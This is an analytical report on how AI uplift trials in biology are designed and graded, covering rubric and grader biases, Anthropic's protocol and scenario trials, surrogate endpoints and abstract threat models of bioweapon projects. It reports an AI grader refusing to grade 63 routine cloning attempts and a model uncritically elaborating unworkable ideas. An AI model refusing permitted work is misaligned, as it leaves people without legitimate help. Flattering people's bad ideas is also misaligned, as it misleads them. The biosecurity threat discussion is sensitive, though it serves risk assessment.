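Researchers can reduce this bias by giving everyone the same form, with a heading for each part of the plan and a word limit, and by asking for every detail needed to carry it out. Judges can then ask short follow-up questions to find out whether participants didn't know a missing detail or just didn't write it down. The rubric should deduct points for wrong or irrelevant material, so that participants don't gain by padding their answers. *BioMARS 2.0* deducts two points for each unrelated experimental procedure, but nothing for related extra material.

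Adjusting scores for length in the analysis is riskier. If AI helps people find more correct steps, their plans will be longer, and the adjustment will remove part of AI's real benefit.

### Judges who recognise AI prose

Even when judges aren't told which arm a plan came from, they can recognize a chatbot's headings and phrasing. They may then score the plan higher because it looks thorough, or lower because they distrust AI.

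A standard form helps here too. An editor who doesn't know which arm each plan came from could also rewrite every plan in the same plain style. The editor must not correct the science, which a language model might do if used as the editor.

After grading, researchers can ask the judges to guess which arm each plan came from. With 50 plans split equally between two arms, random guessing would get about 25 right. A judge who gets 40 right has probably noticed a difference between the arms, but it may be in quality rather than style, because judges may assume that the better plans had help from AI. Asking judges to explain each guess would help to separate the two.

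### From a plan to the laboratory

A good plan can still fail if the person using it can't carry it out. Walsh criticizes both 2024 studies on this point, and both sets of researchers acknowledge the problem. A rubric can also measure the wrong things. The *BIABench* rubric measured whether AI agents had carried out and reported an analysis professionally, and nearly all of them had. Those marks were only weakly related to whether the results were right, even when a human expert applied the rubric.

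Researchers can test a rubric on a harmless task by carrying out some of the graded plans. For cloning, technicians who don't know the scores would follow each plan exactly, including its mistakes, and count the correct clones. If plans that score 8 succeed no more often than plans that score 5, the extra three points mean little. Sivakumar and colleagues drew their tasks from real experiments but still caution that their scores don't directly measure whether AI improves results in the lab.

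### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many recent benchmarks use language models as graders. These graders make mistakes, some of which favour text written by models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied rubrics whose items a program could check. A model grading an answer that failed an item could be over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the model had written the answer itself. On a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. If the scores are out of 100, 10 points equals one point on a ten-point scale, which is more than the gain OpenAI found for experts. This comparison is rough because trial participants usually edit what a model gives them.

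Grading of biology protocols shows some sign of the same bias. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra as their grader and had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks. The two gave the same mark on 81.2% of comparisons, but Claude Opus 5's scores were higher by an average of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. For its own answers they were higher by 0.106, the largest increase for any model. GPT-5.6 Terra had also scored Claude Opus 5's answers highest, and better answers generally got larger increases, so self-preference may explain only part of the difference.

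Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that telling the graders the model's identity changed the bias by only about 8%. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it either. Pombal and colleagues found that using several models as judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A trial can also choose a grader from a different developer than the model its participants used, though that grader might still give higher scores to the general style of AI writing.

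The best check on a model grader is to compare its marks with those of human experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against experts, against another automated grader or not at all. For full credit, they must also report a measure of agreement. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well models repair and translate laboratory protocols, had two experts independently regrade a 30% sample of the responses. They used the same rubrics as the model graders and did not know which model wrote each response or what marks it had received.

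Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both may miss the same errors. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) used Claude Mythos 5.1 to check pass/fail results on cloning tasks. It agreed with the original results 89.7% of the time (kappa 0.76). But it refused to grade 63 of the 450 attempts because of its safety policy, although cloning is routine work. Refusals could be more frequent in trials with hazardous tasks. If the model refused to grade detailed plans more often than others, the remaining grades would be a biased sample.

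A grader's mistakes can also make uplift look smaller. In *BIABench*, the model grader passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed and failed 7% of those the expert had passed. A grader with those error rates would measure only about two thirds of a real change. If AI cut the share of faulty items from 30% to 20%, the measured fall would be less than seven percentage points.

An uplift trial should validate its AI grader against expert scores separately in each arm. If the grader scores every plan 0.3 points higher than experts do, the difference between the arms doesn't change. But if it adds 0.8 points to plans written with AI and 0.3 to the others, the trial will overstate uplift by half a point.

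## What have graded protocols shown in trials with PhD biologists since 2025?

With recent AI models, biologists with doctorates have written clearly better virology protocols than they could with the internet alone. But in the most detailed published comparison, none of them wrote one that would have worked. These results come from Anthropic's trials. A May 2026 literature review found no other developer with an expert protocol trial since OpenAI's in 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta. (It didn't count OpenAI's older trial.)

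### The protocol trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with that model in April, gives the fullest account of such a trial. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. The participants had doctorates in biology but no expertise in biological weapons or defence against them, and they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. The method is already published, so the task tested whether they could find and assemble existing knowledge.

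The comparison had four arms:

- six people with only the internet
- ten people with Claude Opus 4.6
- twelve people with Mythos Preview, in a version without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do
- five runs in which Mythos Preview wrote the protocol by itself, with extra software tools

The rubric had 96 points and 18 gates, each checking for one critical failure. A cloning plan with the wrong gene would fail a gate, while one with a needlessly long incubation would only lose points. The number of failed gates also gives a pass/fail result, because a protocol can work only if it fails none.

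### The results

The table also includes an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, which had its own internet-only arm of 11 people. Scores are fractions of the available points.

| Model | People using it | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Average score | Average score with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.61 | about 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
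| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Some of these figures are less certain. Anthropic shows the 2026 control arm's results in a chart but not in the text. The scores of 0.64 and 0.37 come from the May 2026 literature review. The text doesn't give the control arm's number of critical failures, but it was presumably well above 6.6, because Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with AI had significantly fewer than people without it.

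In 2025 Anthropic reported an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for Opus 4.5, but its later documents give 0.61 and 5.6 without explaining the revision. The original score was 1.97 times that of the internet-only arm, which implies that arm scored about 0.34.

### What pass/fail scoring would have shown

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The model's own protocols had between three and five. A pass/fail measure would therefore have shown a floor effect, with zero successes in every arm.

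Zero successes among twelve people is also only weak evidence that success is impossible. If one in ten such biologists could write a working protocol with Mythos Preview, a group of twelve would have no successes 28% of the time.

Pass/fail scoring would probably have missed even the level of performance that Anthropic was looking for. Before the trial, Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the gates. Suppose a group averages exactly 1.8, and each gate fails independently with a probability of 10%. The share of protocols with no critical failures would be

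0.9^18 = 0.15

so about two of the twelve people would succeed. If nobody in the control arm of six did, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.53. The trial would have found what it was designed to find, and the pass/fail analysis would have called it luck.

Anthropic reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than those written with the internet alone. It doesn't name the test or give the spread of the scores, but the claim is easy to believe. With arms of twelve and six, a difference of 0.27 is significant in a t-test if the standard deviation is below about 0.25, which would be a very wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

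The size of the difference is much less certain. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.11 to 0.43. The control arm also had only six people, and Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment in its description of the trial.

### What the two results allow one to conclude

The absence of complete protocols shows only that these people, with this model and 16 hours, didn't write a protocol that would work exactly as written. The higher scores show that AI did help them, but not that they came closer to success in proportion to the points they gained, because a protocol fails whether it has four fatal errors or seven.

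The number of critical failures matters more if someone can correct them. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each failure, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of them is 0.8^7, or 21%, for a protocol with seven failures, and 0.8^4, or 41%, for one with four. If the reviewer has only a 50% chance of catching each failure, those figures fall to 0.8% and 6%. Fewer failures could therefore make a protocol considerably easier to fix, though how much easier depends on the reviewer. The trial didn't measure this, and some critical failures are surely harder to notice than others.

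A high score for a written plan doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, and Anthropic emphasises that this procedure is difficult even for experts. The gates are based on expert judgement about what would fail, and nobody has reported testing that judgement experimentally.

The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote by itself averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, and all five scored at or above the middle of the biologists' range. The difference of 0.3 is too small to be meaningful with five runs, but there is no sign that the biologists' training added anything to what the model could do alone on this task. The trial may therefore measure the model's own knowledge as much as how experts use it. Experts could contribute more when a task requires judgement that published sources don't supply.

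### Comparing one model with another

Opus 4.6 is probably not less useful to biologists than the older Opus 4.5, although the table seems to show that they did worse with it. Participants had 16 hours to work in either case, but those in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread the hours over four days, while those in the later arms had three. Anthropic warns that this may account for some of the differences. An extra night can help someone notice a mistake.

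Chance could also explain the gap. The best protocol in the Opus 4.6 arm had two critical failures and the arm's average was 6.6, so its standard deviation was at least 1.6. With ten people in each arm, a difference of one failure would be borderline significant at best, even if everyone with Opus 4.5 had the same number of critical failures.

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is larger, at 2.3 fewer critical failures, and both groups had three days. The difference would be statistically significant if the standard deviation within each group were below about 2.6, which is plausible but not certain. Anthropic claims only that the Mythos Preview protocols were better on average. It had already published the Opus 4.6 result in February, so the two groups probably did the task at different times, and they may have differed in other ways too.

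Comparing each model's result with its own control arm is fairer. The score with Mythos Preview was 0.64, against 0.37 in its control arm, a difference of 0.27. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 0.27 or 0.33, depending on whether the revised or the original score is right. These differences don't suggest that Mythos Preview gave more uplift than Opus 4.5, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial improvement. Mythos Preview's critical-failure counts look better, but they can't be compared in the same way without the control arms' counts.

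The choice of control group can determine whether a result reaches a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic treated a doubling of the control group's score as an important signal, and Opus 4.5 just missed it at 1.97 times. An earlier trial with Claude Opus 4 allowed only two days, and its control group scored about 0.27, judging by the uplift Anthropic reported. Compared with that lower score, the Opus 4.5 result would have been 2.4 times as high, enough to exceed the threshold. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same four days as the Opus 4.5 group.

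A threshold based on doubling the control score is also limited by the ceiling effect, because no group can double a score above 0.5.

Answer length may have distorted OpenAI's comparison between arms, and it can distort comparisons between models too. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model released in June, scored 0.77 on an automated virology task, while Mythos Preview scored 0.81, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewarded, and doesn't regard it as a real loss of capability.

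### A mark that moved

For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic set the threshold at 4.5 critical failures, or 25% of the gates. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met that threshold, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8.

The timing of the change makes it less suspicious. Anthropic announced the stricter mark in February 2026 together with the Opus 4.6 result of 6.6, which met neither the old mark nor the new one. The change therefore didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, and it was public two months before the Mythos Preview result. Anthropic said that, after consulting experts, it considered the new mark more representative of the problems people would face in turning a complex protocol into physical work.

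The calculation used for the 1.8 mark supports that reasoning. If gates fail independently and with equal probability, a group that averages 4.5 failures per protocol will produce a flawless one about once in 180 attempts, and a group that averages 1.8 will do so about once in seven. Flawless protocols would probably be more common than this at either average, because some people understand the procedure much better than others and failures would cluster among those who understand it less. The older mark of 4.5 was a warning that people were improving, whereas 1.8 is closer to a sign that some of them could succeed.

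An early warning is also useful, especially when the next model may arrive within months. Anthropic could have kept both thresholds and attached a different response to each. Someone who checks only whether a model reached the current threshold will see the same result for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors and the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

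### Requiring uplift and feasibility together

In another trial, Anthropic asked ten PhD biologists to use Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. They too had no background in weapons or defence and could spend up to 16 hours on the task. Several outside experts independently graded each plan.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if a single plan had been both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out. The results also had to be distinguishable from those of earlier models. Requiring both improvement and credibility makes sense because a workable plan is evidence of uplift only if the model helped, and that uplift is evidence of danger only if the plan would work.

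No plan met both conditions. Even the best-rated plans had technical gaps, and the graders thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This could raise a plan's score for detail without making it more likely to succeed.

The trial is weaker than the criterion. Anthropic describes no group working without the model, so the graders had to judge from a finished plan how much the model had contributed. Because one outstanding plan is enough to meet the criterion, the result also depends on how many people take part. If 5% of such biologists could write a qualifying plan, a trial of ten would include at least one of them only 40% of the time. Anthropic was right to report the graders' comments as well as the verdict, because the verdict alone gives little information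 about how close anyone came to qualifying.

A trial that Anthropic reported in February 2026 also set two conditions, but it included a control group. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows, some with a model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Anthropic decided before the trial that it would need to see both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded.

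People with AI scored about twice as high as those without it, and more of them wrote high-scoring reports. But the graders didn't broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second condition wasn't met. Results didn't differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As in the protocol trial, AI improved graded scores, but nobody met the absolute standard.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the catastrophic-scenario trial to use five teams of three, each made up of a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. The reported uplift is the teams' own impression, and METR's trial with software developers showed that such impressions can be very wrong. Using teams may be more realistic, but it leaves only five independent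 results from 15 people.

Anthropic did include a control group in a separate written trial about chemical threats, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others, also with doctorates, had only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift as significant but does not publish scores. With groups this small, a Mann–Whitney test can reach significance only if the chemist without AI scores higher in at most one of the 21 possible pairings between the groups.

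### Can AI make up for missing expertise?

Anthropic has also used a defensive task to test whether a model can substitute for specialist knowledge. Teams had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, and every team had the latest Claude model. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the others were general microbiologists.

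| | Mythos 5 exercise, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1 exercise, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist teams | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility | Specialist teams scored slightly higher overall |

Anthropic reports that graders in the September exercise could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and received the highest mark for innovation. Specialists noticed some things the model missed, such as a conflict between two parts of a proposed solution. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

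That conclusion is plausible, but these exercises can't establish it. All the teams had AI, so we don't know how large the gap would have been without it. Perhaps the specialists would have done much better without AI, and the model closed the gap. Or perhaps the task depended mainly on general biology and skill with language models, and the gap would have been small anyway.

The samples are also too small to show that specialists and generalists perform equally well. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take both of the top two places among six teams one time in five by chance. In the September exercise, a grader guessing at random which two of the five plans came from specialists would name both correctly one time in ten. Even a perfect identification by a single grader would therefore not have been statistically significant, so the graders' failure to identify the specialists'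 plans is weak evidence that the plans were equally good.

A stronger trial would have four groups, with specialists and generalists each working both with and without AI. The quantity of interest would be

(generalists' gain from AI) − (specialists' gain from AI)

A positive result would mean that AI narrows the gap. Such a trial would need to be large. With the same total number of people and the same spread, the standard error of this difference is twice that of AI's average effect, so detecting a difference as large as that effect would take four times as many people. A harmless task, such as planning a difficult cloning project, would work as well as any other.

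Graders in the June exercise also estimated how long the teams' plans would have taken without AI. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5, while the teams had spent 16 hours using AI. No team worked without AI, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured. In September, seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model, but this was not tested either.

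### The trials that Anthropic dropped

The protocol trial does not appear among the evaluations of Mythos 5, and Anthropic gives no reason in its account of the model's biological testing. Anthropic probably left it out because the result would have changed little. The trial concerned a known procedure, and Anthropic already had safeguards in place on the assumption that its models might help with known biological threats. It had shifted its focus to novel threats, for which it kept the scenario trial and added the exercise with specialists.

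By September the scenario trial was missing too. Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 lists neither trial and relies instead on the crop exercise, automated tests and red-teaming, in which experts and others probe a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic explains that it may omit laborious methods such as uplift trials when a model doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This could exempt many releases. In May, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier.

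The exemption is reasonable when a more capable model has already been through the same trial, but this is no longer the case for protocol writing. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 significantly more capable in biology than Mythos Preview, but there is no protocol result for Mythos 5 to compare with the earlier average of 4.3 critical failures. The published trials therefore don't show whether biologists using the newer model would write protocols with fewer critical failures.

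## When does a faster or better expert mean a greater threat?

Suppose a trial finds that AI lets biologists clone the gene for a fluorescent protein in 40% less time. To conclude that AI has also made an attack more likely or more harmful, someone would have to accept four premises:

1. The task in the trial resembles a step that an attacker would have to complete.
2. That step limits the whole project.
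3. The gain survives outside the study.
4. A quicker or better project is likelier to succeed, or does more harm.

The same premises apply if the gain is fewer errors or a higher protocol score. If any of them is false, the trial's result may still be correct, but it is not evidence that the threat has grown.

Even if all four hold, the threat may grow by less than the measured gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the novice laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

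### Surrogate measures in medicine

Medical researchers have long made this kind of inference using surrogate measures, which are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome of real interest. For example, a trial of a heart drug might record blood pressure instead of deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials recording how patients feel, function or survive are expensive, so researchers have a strong incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up.

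Uplift researchers have an even stronger reason to use surrogates, because they can't let anyone carry out an attack and real attacks are too rare to use as an outcome measure. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera finds only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To apply this definition, he required that the surrogate predict the true outcome and that it capture the treatment's whole effect. In simplified form, the second requirement is

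P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate)

This means that among patients with the same result on the surrogate, the true outcome is unrelated to which treatment they had. In an uplift study, a biologist who clones the gene in ten days with AI would need to have the same chance of completing a larger project as one who clones it in ten days without AI. That is doubtful, because the biologist with AI can also ask it about the next step, while the one without it may have learned more from her own mistakes.

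Whether a measure qualifies as a surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, cloning time might be a reasonable surrogate when testing a chatbot that answers technical questions, but a poor one when testing an AI agent that also manages the project.

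Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that Prentice's requirements are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for binary outcomes. A continuous measure that meets the requirements therefore doesn't automatically meet the definition.

### A surrogate that misled

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that many people mistake correlation with the true outcome for proof that a measure is a good surrogate. In their best-known example, people with one type of irregular heartbeat had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing it after a heart attack would save lives. Three new drugs suppressed it, and American regulators approved them for patients with severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

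A randomised trial then tested whether the three drugs, which had all improved the surrogate, also prevented deaths. Researchers stopped testing two of them early, and in the final count 63 patients taking those two had died, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Later results showed that the third drug also increased the risk of death.

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail. The table pairs each with a possible equivalent in an uplift trial.

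| Why the surrogate fails | Possible equivalent in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| It isn't part of the process that leads to the outcome | AI makes written plans longer, which raises their scores but not their chance of working |
| The treatment affects only one of several causes | AI speeds up cloning but doesn't help anyone get equipment |
| The treatment works through a cause that the surrogate doesn't register | AI helps to organise the project, but cloning takes as long as before |
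| The treatment has separate effects of its own | The user's questions alert the company that runs the model |

The third failure leads to false reassurance, because the threat grows while the measured outcome stays the same. The other failures make the threat look larger than it is.

Fleming and DeMets still consider surrogates useful in early trials, for deciding whether a treatment deserves a definitive trial. Uplift researchers can similarly use completion times and protocol scores to decide which AI systems need closer study. But they can never run a definitive trial, so they have to support each premise with argument and indirect evidence.

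### Does the task resemble a step that matters?

Results on one kind of task can be a poor guide to results on another. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the novice laboratory trial, LLMs produced no detectable rise in the completion rate. Anyone who had used the first result to predict the second would have been badly wrong, although the studies don't test this directly because they had different participants, tasks and measures.

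Tacit knowledge may explain some of the gap. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade learned almost by apprenticeship, and says that having the recipe for a soufflé doesn't mean you can bake one.

This objection is weaker for experts, because they already have laboratory training. A molecular biologist who has never used a particular technique may lack only the information in a good protocol. Improving a written plan is therefore more likely to improve an expert's laboratory work than a novice's, provided that the expert has the practical skills the plan requires. Researchers can check this by asking experts to carry out their own plans for harmless tasks.

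Trials can also leave out steps outside laboratory work. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations test how well models can guide people through design and production in a laboratory. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication that the operational side is less well understood. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon, but it could have killed hundreds if it had released the chemical as first planned. A trial that timed only production would have missed the release, the step that limited the harm.

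### Does that step limit the project?

A large saving on one part of a project may be a small saving overall. If a part takes a share s of the total time, and AI cuts the time for that part by a fraction c, then

cut in total time = s × c

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a project takes 100 weeks, 30 of which are laboratory work that AI can speed up. Cutting the laboratory time by 40% would reduce it to 18 weeks and the whole project to 88, a saving of 12%. Even if AI reduced the laboratory time to zero, the project would still take 70 weeks.

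This calculation assumes that the parts happen one after another. If the 30 weeks of work ran alongside a 40-week wait for something else, cutting the work to 18 weeks would not save any time.

The main objection to the second premise is that something other than technical skill limits most projects. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and concludes that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make, and partly because they are difficult to control and less suited than other weapons to almost any practical aim. AI can also make other weapons easier to use, so it may not make biological ones relatively more attractive. Transformer adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Saving experts time won't give them a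 motive if that is what they lack.

The opposing view is that technology has been the main limit. The blog post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Past attacks can't settle the disagreement, because a shortage of either motive or ability would make attacks rare. An uplift trial can't settle it either, because its participants have no motive to cause harm.

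Even people who have the motive will be limited by different steps. A biologist who can do everything except one technique may be stuck indefinitely without AI that teaches it to her, while a colleague who already knows the technique would only save time by using AI. A trial that reports the average time saved combines these two benefits, although the first is much more relevant to the threat.

### Getting through every step

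*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the steps between intending to cause harm and causing it, built to examine whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with many. An actor must pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and power follows a power-law distribution, in which weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

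A simpler version with only two kinds of actor shows how the number of steps matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step and one strong actor has a 90% chance. The table shows the expected number of successes if they all try.

| Steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes for one strong actor |
|---|---|---|
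| 6 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73 |

A success would almost certainly be the work of the strong actor if there are six steps, and of a weak one if there are three. The full model in *Who Should We Fear More* behaves the same way. If an event occurs, the expected perpetrator is highly powered, but weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source as the number of steps falls.

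If AI makes a step easy for everyone, the effect is similar to removing the step. Weak actors gain most, because they were likely to fail it. When steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on overall success. For example, someone with a 90% chance of passing each of two steps and a 10% chance of passing a third has an 8.1% chance of passing all three. Raising one of the 90% chances to 100% increases the overall chance to 9%, while raising the 10% chance to 20% doubles the overall chance to 16.2%.

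The model does not include time, so if AI helps experts finish a step sooner that they would have passed anyway, their chance of success does not change. Reducing fatal errors at the hardest step would raise that chance directly.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only well-resourced, deliberate programmes could cause a global catastrophe, because it is so hard to test how a new organism would spread outside the laboratory. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He thinks AI can't remove this obstacle, because the missing information has to come from the real world. If he is right, a trial that shows faster laboratory work has measured a part of the project that hardly matters.

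Montague derives his conclusion from theory and acknowledges the lack of empirical data. The conclusion also applies only to new organisms with very severe consequences, so it is less reassuring about smaller attacks. He presents his argument as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as saying that numerous weak actors pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they say this only of risk chains with few steps, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests.

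### Does the gain survive outside the study?

Trial participants have advantages that an attacker would lack. They have time set aside for the task and no need to hide. In a laboratory trial, they also have equipment and materials. In several trials, the developer or the researchers turned off the model's safeguards. If the public version of a model refused half of a user's questions, and the time saved fell in proportion, a 40% saving on the laboratory work would become 20%. The saving on the whole project in the bottleneck example would then drop from 12% to 6%.

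A trial could also underestimate the threat. Someone outside it could spend months learning to use AI well, could switch to a newer model, and might be far more determined than a volunteer paid by the hour.

The help available without AI may also differ. The novice laboratory trial let participants read online forums but not post questions on them. If participants without AI could have asked people for advice, they might have done better, and AI's advantage would have been smaller. But someone working in secret can't freely ask colleagues for help, so AI might help that person more than it helps an ordinary biologist. A trial could measure how much of AI's benefit other people could provide by adding an arm whose participants can consult a human expert.

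The need for secrecy also affects how many people could carry out such a project. Olvera asked two experts to estimate how many Americans have the resources and skills. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, while Montague put it at 40 to 70. The estimates differed partly because the two disagreed about whether colleagues would notice night-time work in a laboratory. Montague assumed that only one person in 100 could work unsupervised for the hundreds of days required without being discovered. If that is right, the length of a project matters a great deal, because each extra month increases the chance of being caught.

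### Does a quicker project succeed more often?

A secret project can be described as a race between completion and interruption, such as an arrest or the loss of a laboratory. Suppose that completion happens at a constant rate μ and interruption at a constant rate λ. The chance that the project is still running at time t is e^(−(μ+λ)t). Multiplying this by the completion rate and adding up over all times gives

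success probability = ∫ μ × e^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ / (μ + λ)

As before, these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. If the average time to finish is four years and the average time to interruption is one year, then μ is 0.25 a year and λ is 1 a year, so the chance of success is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Cutting the average time to finish by 40%, to 2.4 years, raises μ to 0.417 a year and the chance of success to about 29%.

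But the hypothetical trial found a 40% time saving only in the laboratory work, which in the bottleneck example reduced the total time by only 12%. The average time to finish would fall from 4 years to 3.52, and the chance of success would rise from 20% to about 22%.

The result is different for a programme with official protection. The one in the table has an interruption rate of 0.02 a year, which means an average of 50 years before anything stops it.

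| Cut in total time | Success of the exposed project | Success of the protected programme | Average time to success, protected programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 93% | 3.7 years |
| 12% | 22% | 93% | 3.3 years |
| 40% | 29% | 95% | 2.3 years |

The odds of success are μ/λ, so a 40% cut multiplies them by 1.67 in both cases. But the protected programme was already very likely to succeed, so its chance of success rises by less than three percentage points. The main change is that its result comes about 1.4 years sooner.

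An earlier result could still increase harm. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that he worries less about a state using a biological weapon than about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. A programme that finishes 1.4 years sooner has 1.4 more years in which an accident can happen before any given date. But accidents might become less frequent if AI also helped its staff make fewer mistakes.

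#### How much depends on the assumptions

The race model assumes that a project could finish at any moment, but a project with many steps in sequence is more predictable. If it always took exactly D years, the chance of finishing before an interruption would be e^(−λD). With λ at 1, that chance would be 1.8% for a four-year project and 9.1% for one of 2.4 years. A 40% cut in total time would therefore make success five times as likely, compared with about one and a half times as likely in the race model. A 12% cut would raise the chance from 1.8% to 3.0%. Faster work makes success more likely in both versions, but the size of the increase depends heavily on an assumption about how predictable the finishing time is, which no uplift trial tests.

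The constant interruption rate is another simplification, though it has a precedent in research on secrecy. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* assumes that each conspirator has a small, constant chance of exposing the secret, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved.

This suggests how AI could affect success without changing completion time. If AI let three people do the work of five, λ would fall by about 40%, from 1 to 0.6, and the chance of success would again rise from 20% to 29%. A trial that measured only completion time would find no effect. Conversely, a company's monitoring of its model would cancel the benefit of a 40% time saving if it raised λ from 1 to 1.67. In both cases AI changes the true outcome in a way that completion time doesn't capture, so completion time fails Prentice's requirement.

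Better work raises the threat only if the improvement makes a practical difference. A larger yield, for example, makes no difference to someone who already has enough. Advances in biotechnology can also help the people responding to an outbreak, as Montague notes, so a faster project doesn't necessarily do more harm.

### Experts or novices?

After the novice laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, one critic argued that it had studied the wrong people. The critic imagined a trial in which LLMs cut the time postdocs needed for a cloning task by 40%, compared with their own times using only the internet. In the critic's view, that result would be far more informative about the risk from advanced AI than the finding that undergraduates still couldn't produce a virus.

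The critic points out that Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and that a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters. The critic also expects experts to benefit from each improvement in AI before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Experts may therefore have had uplift for years by the time a trial finds it in novices.

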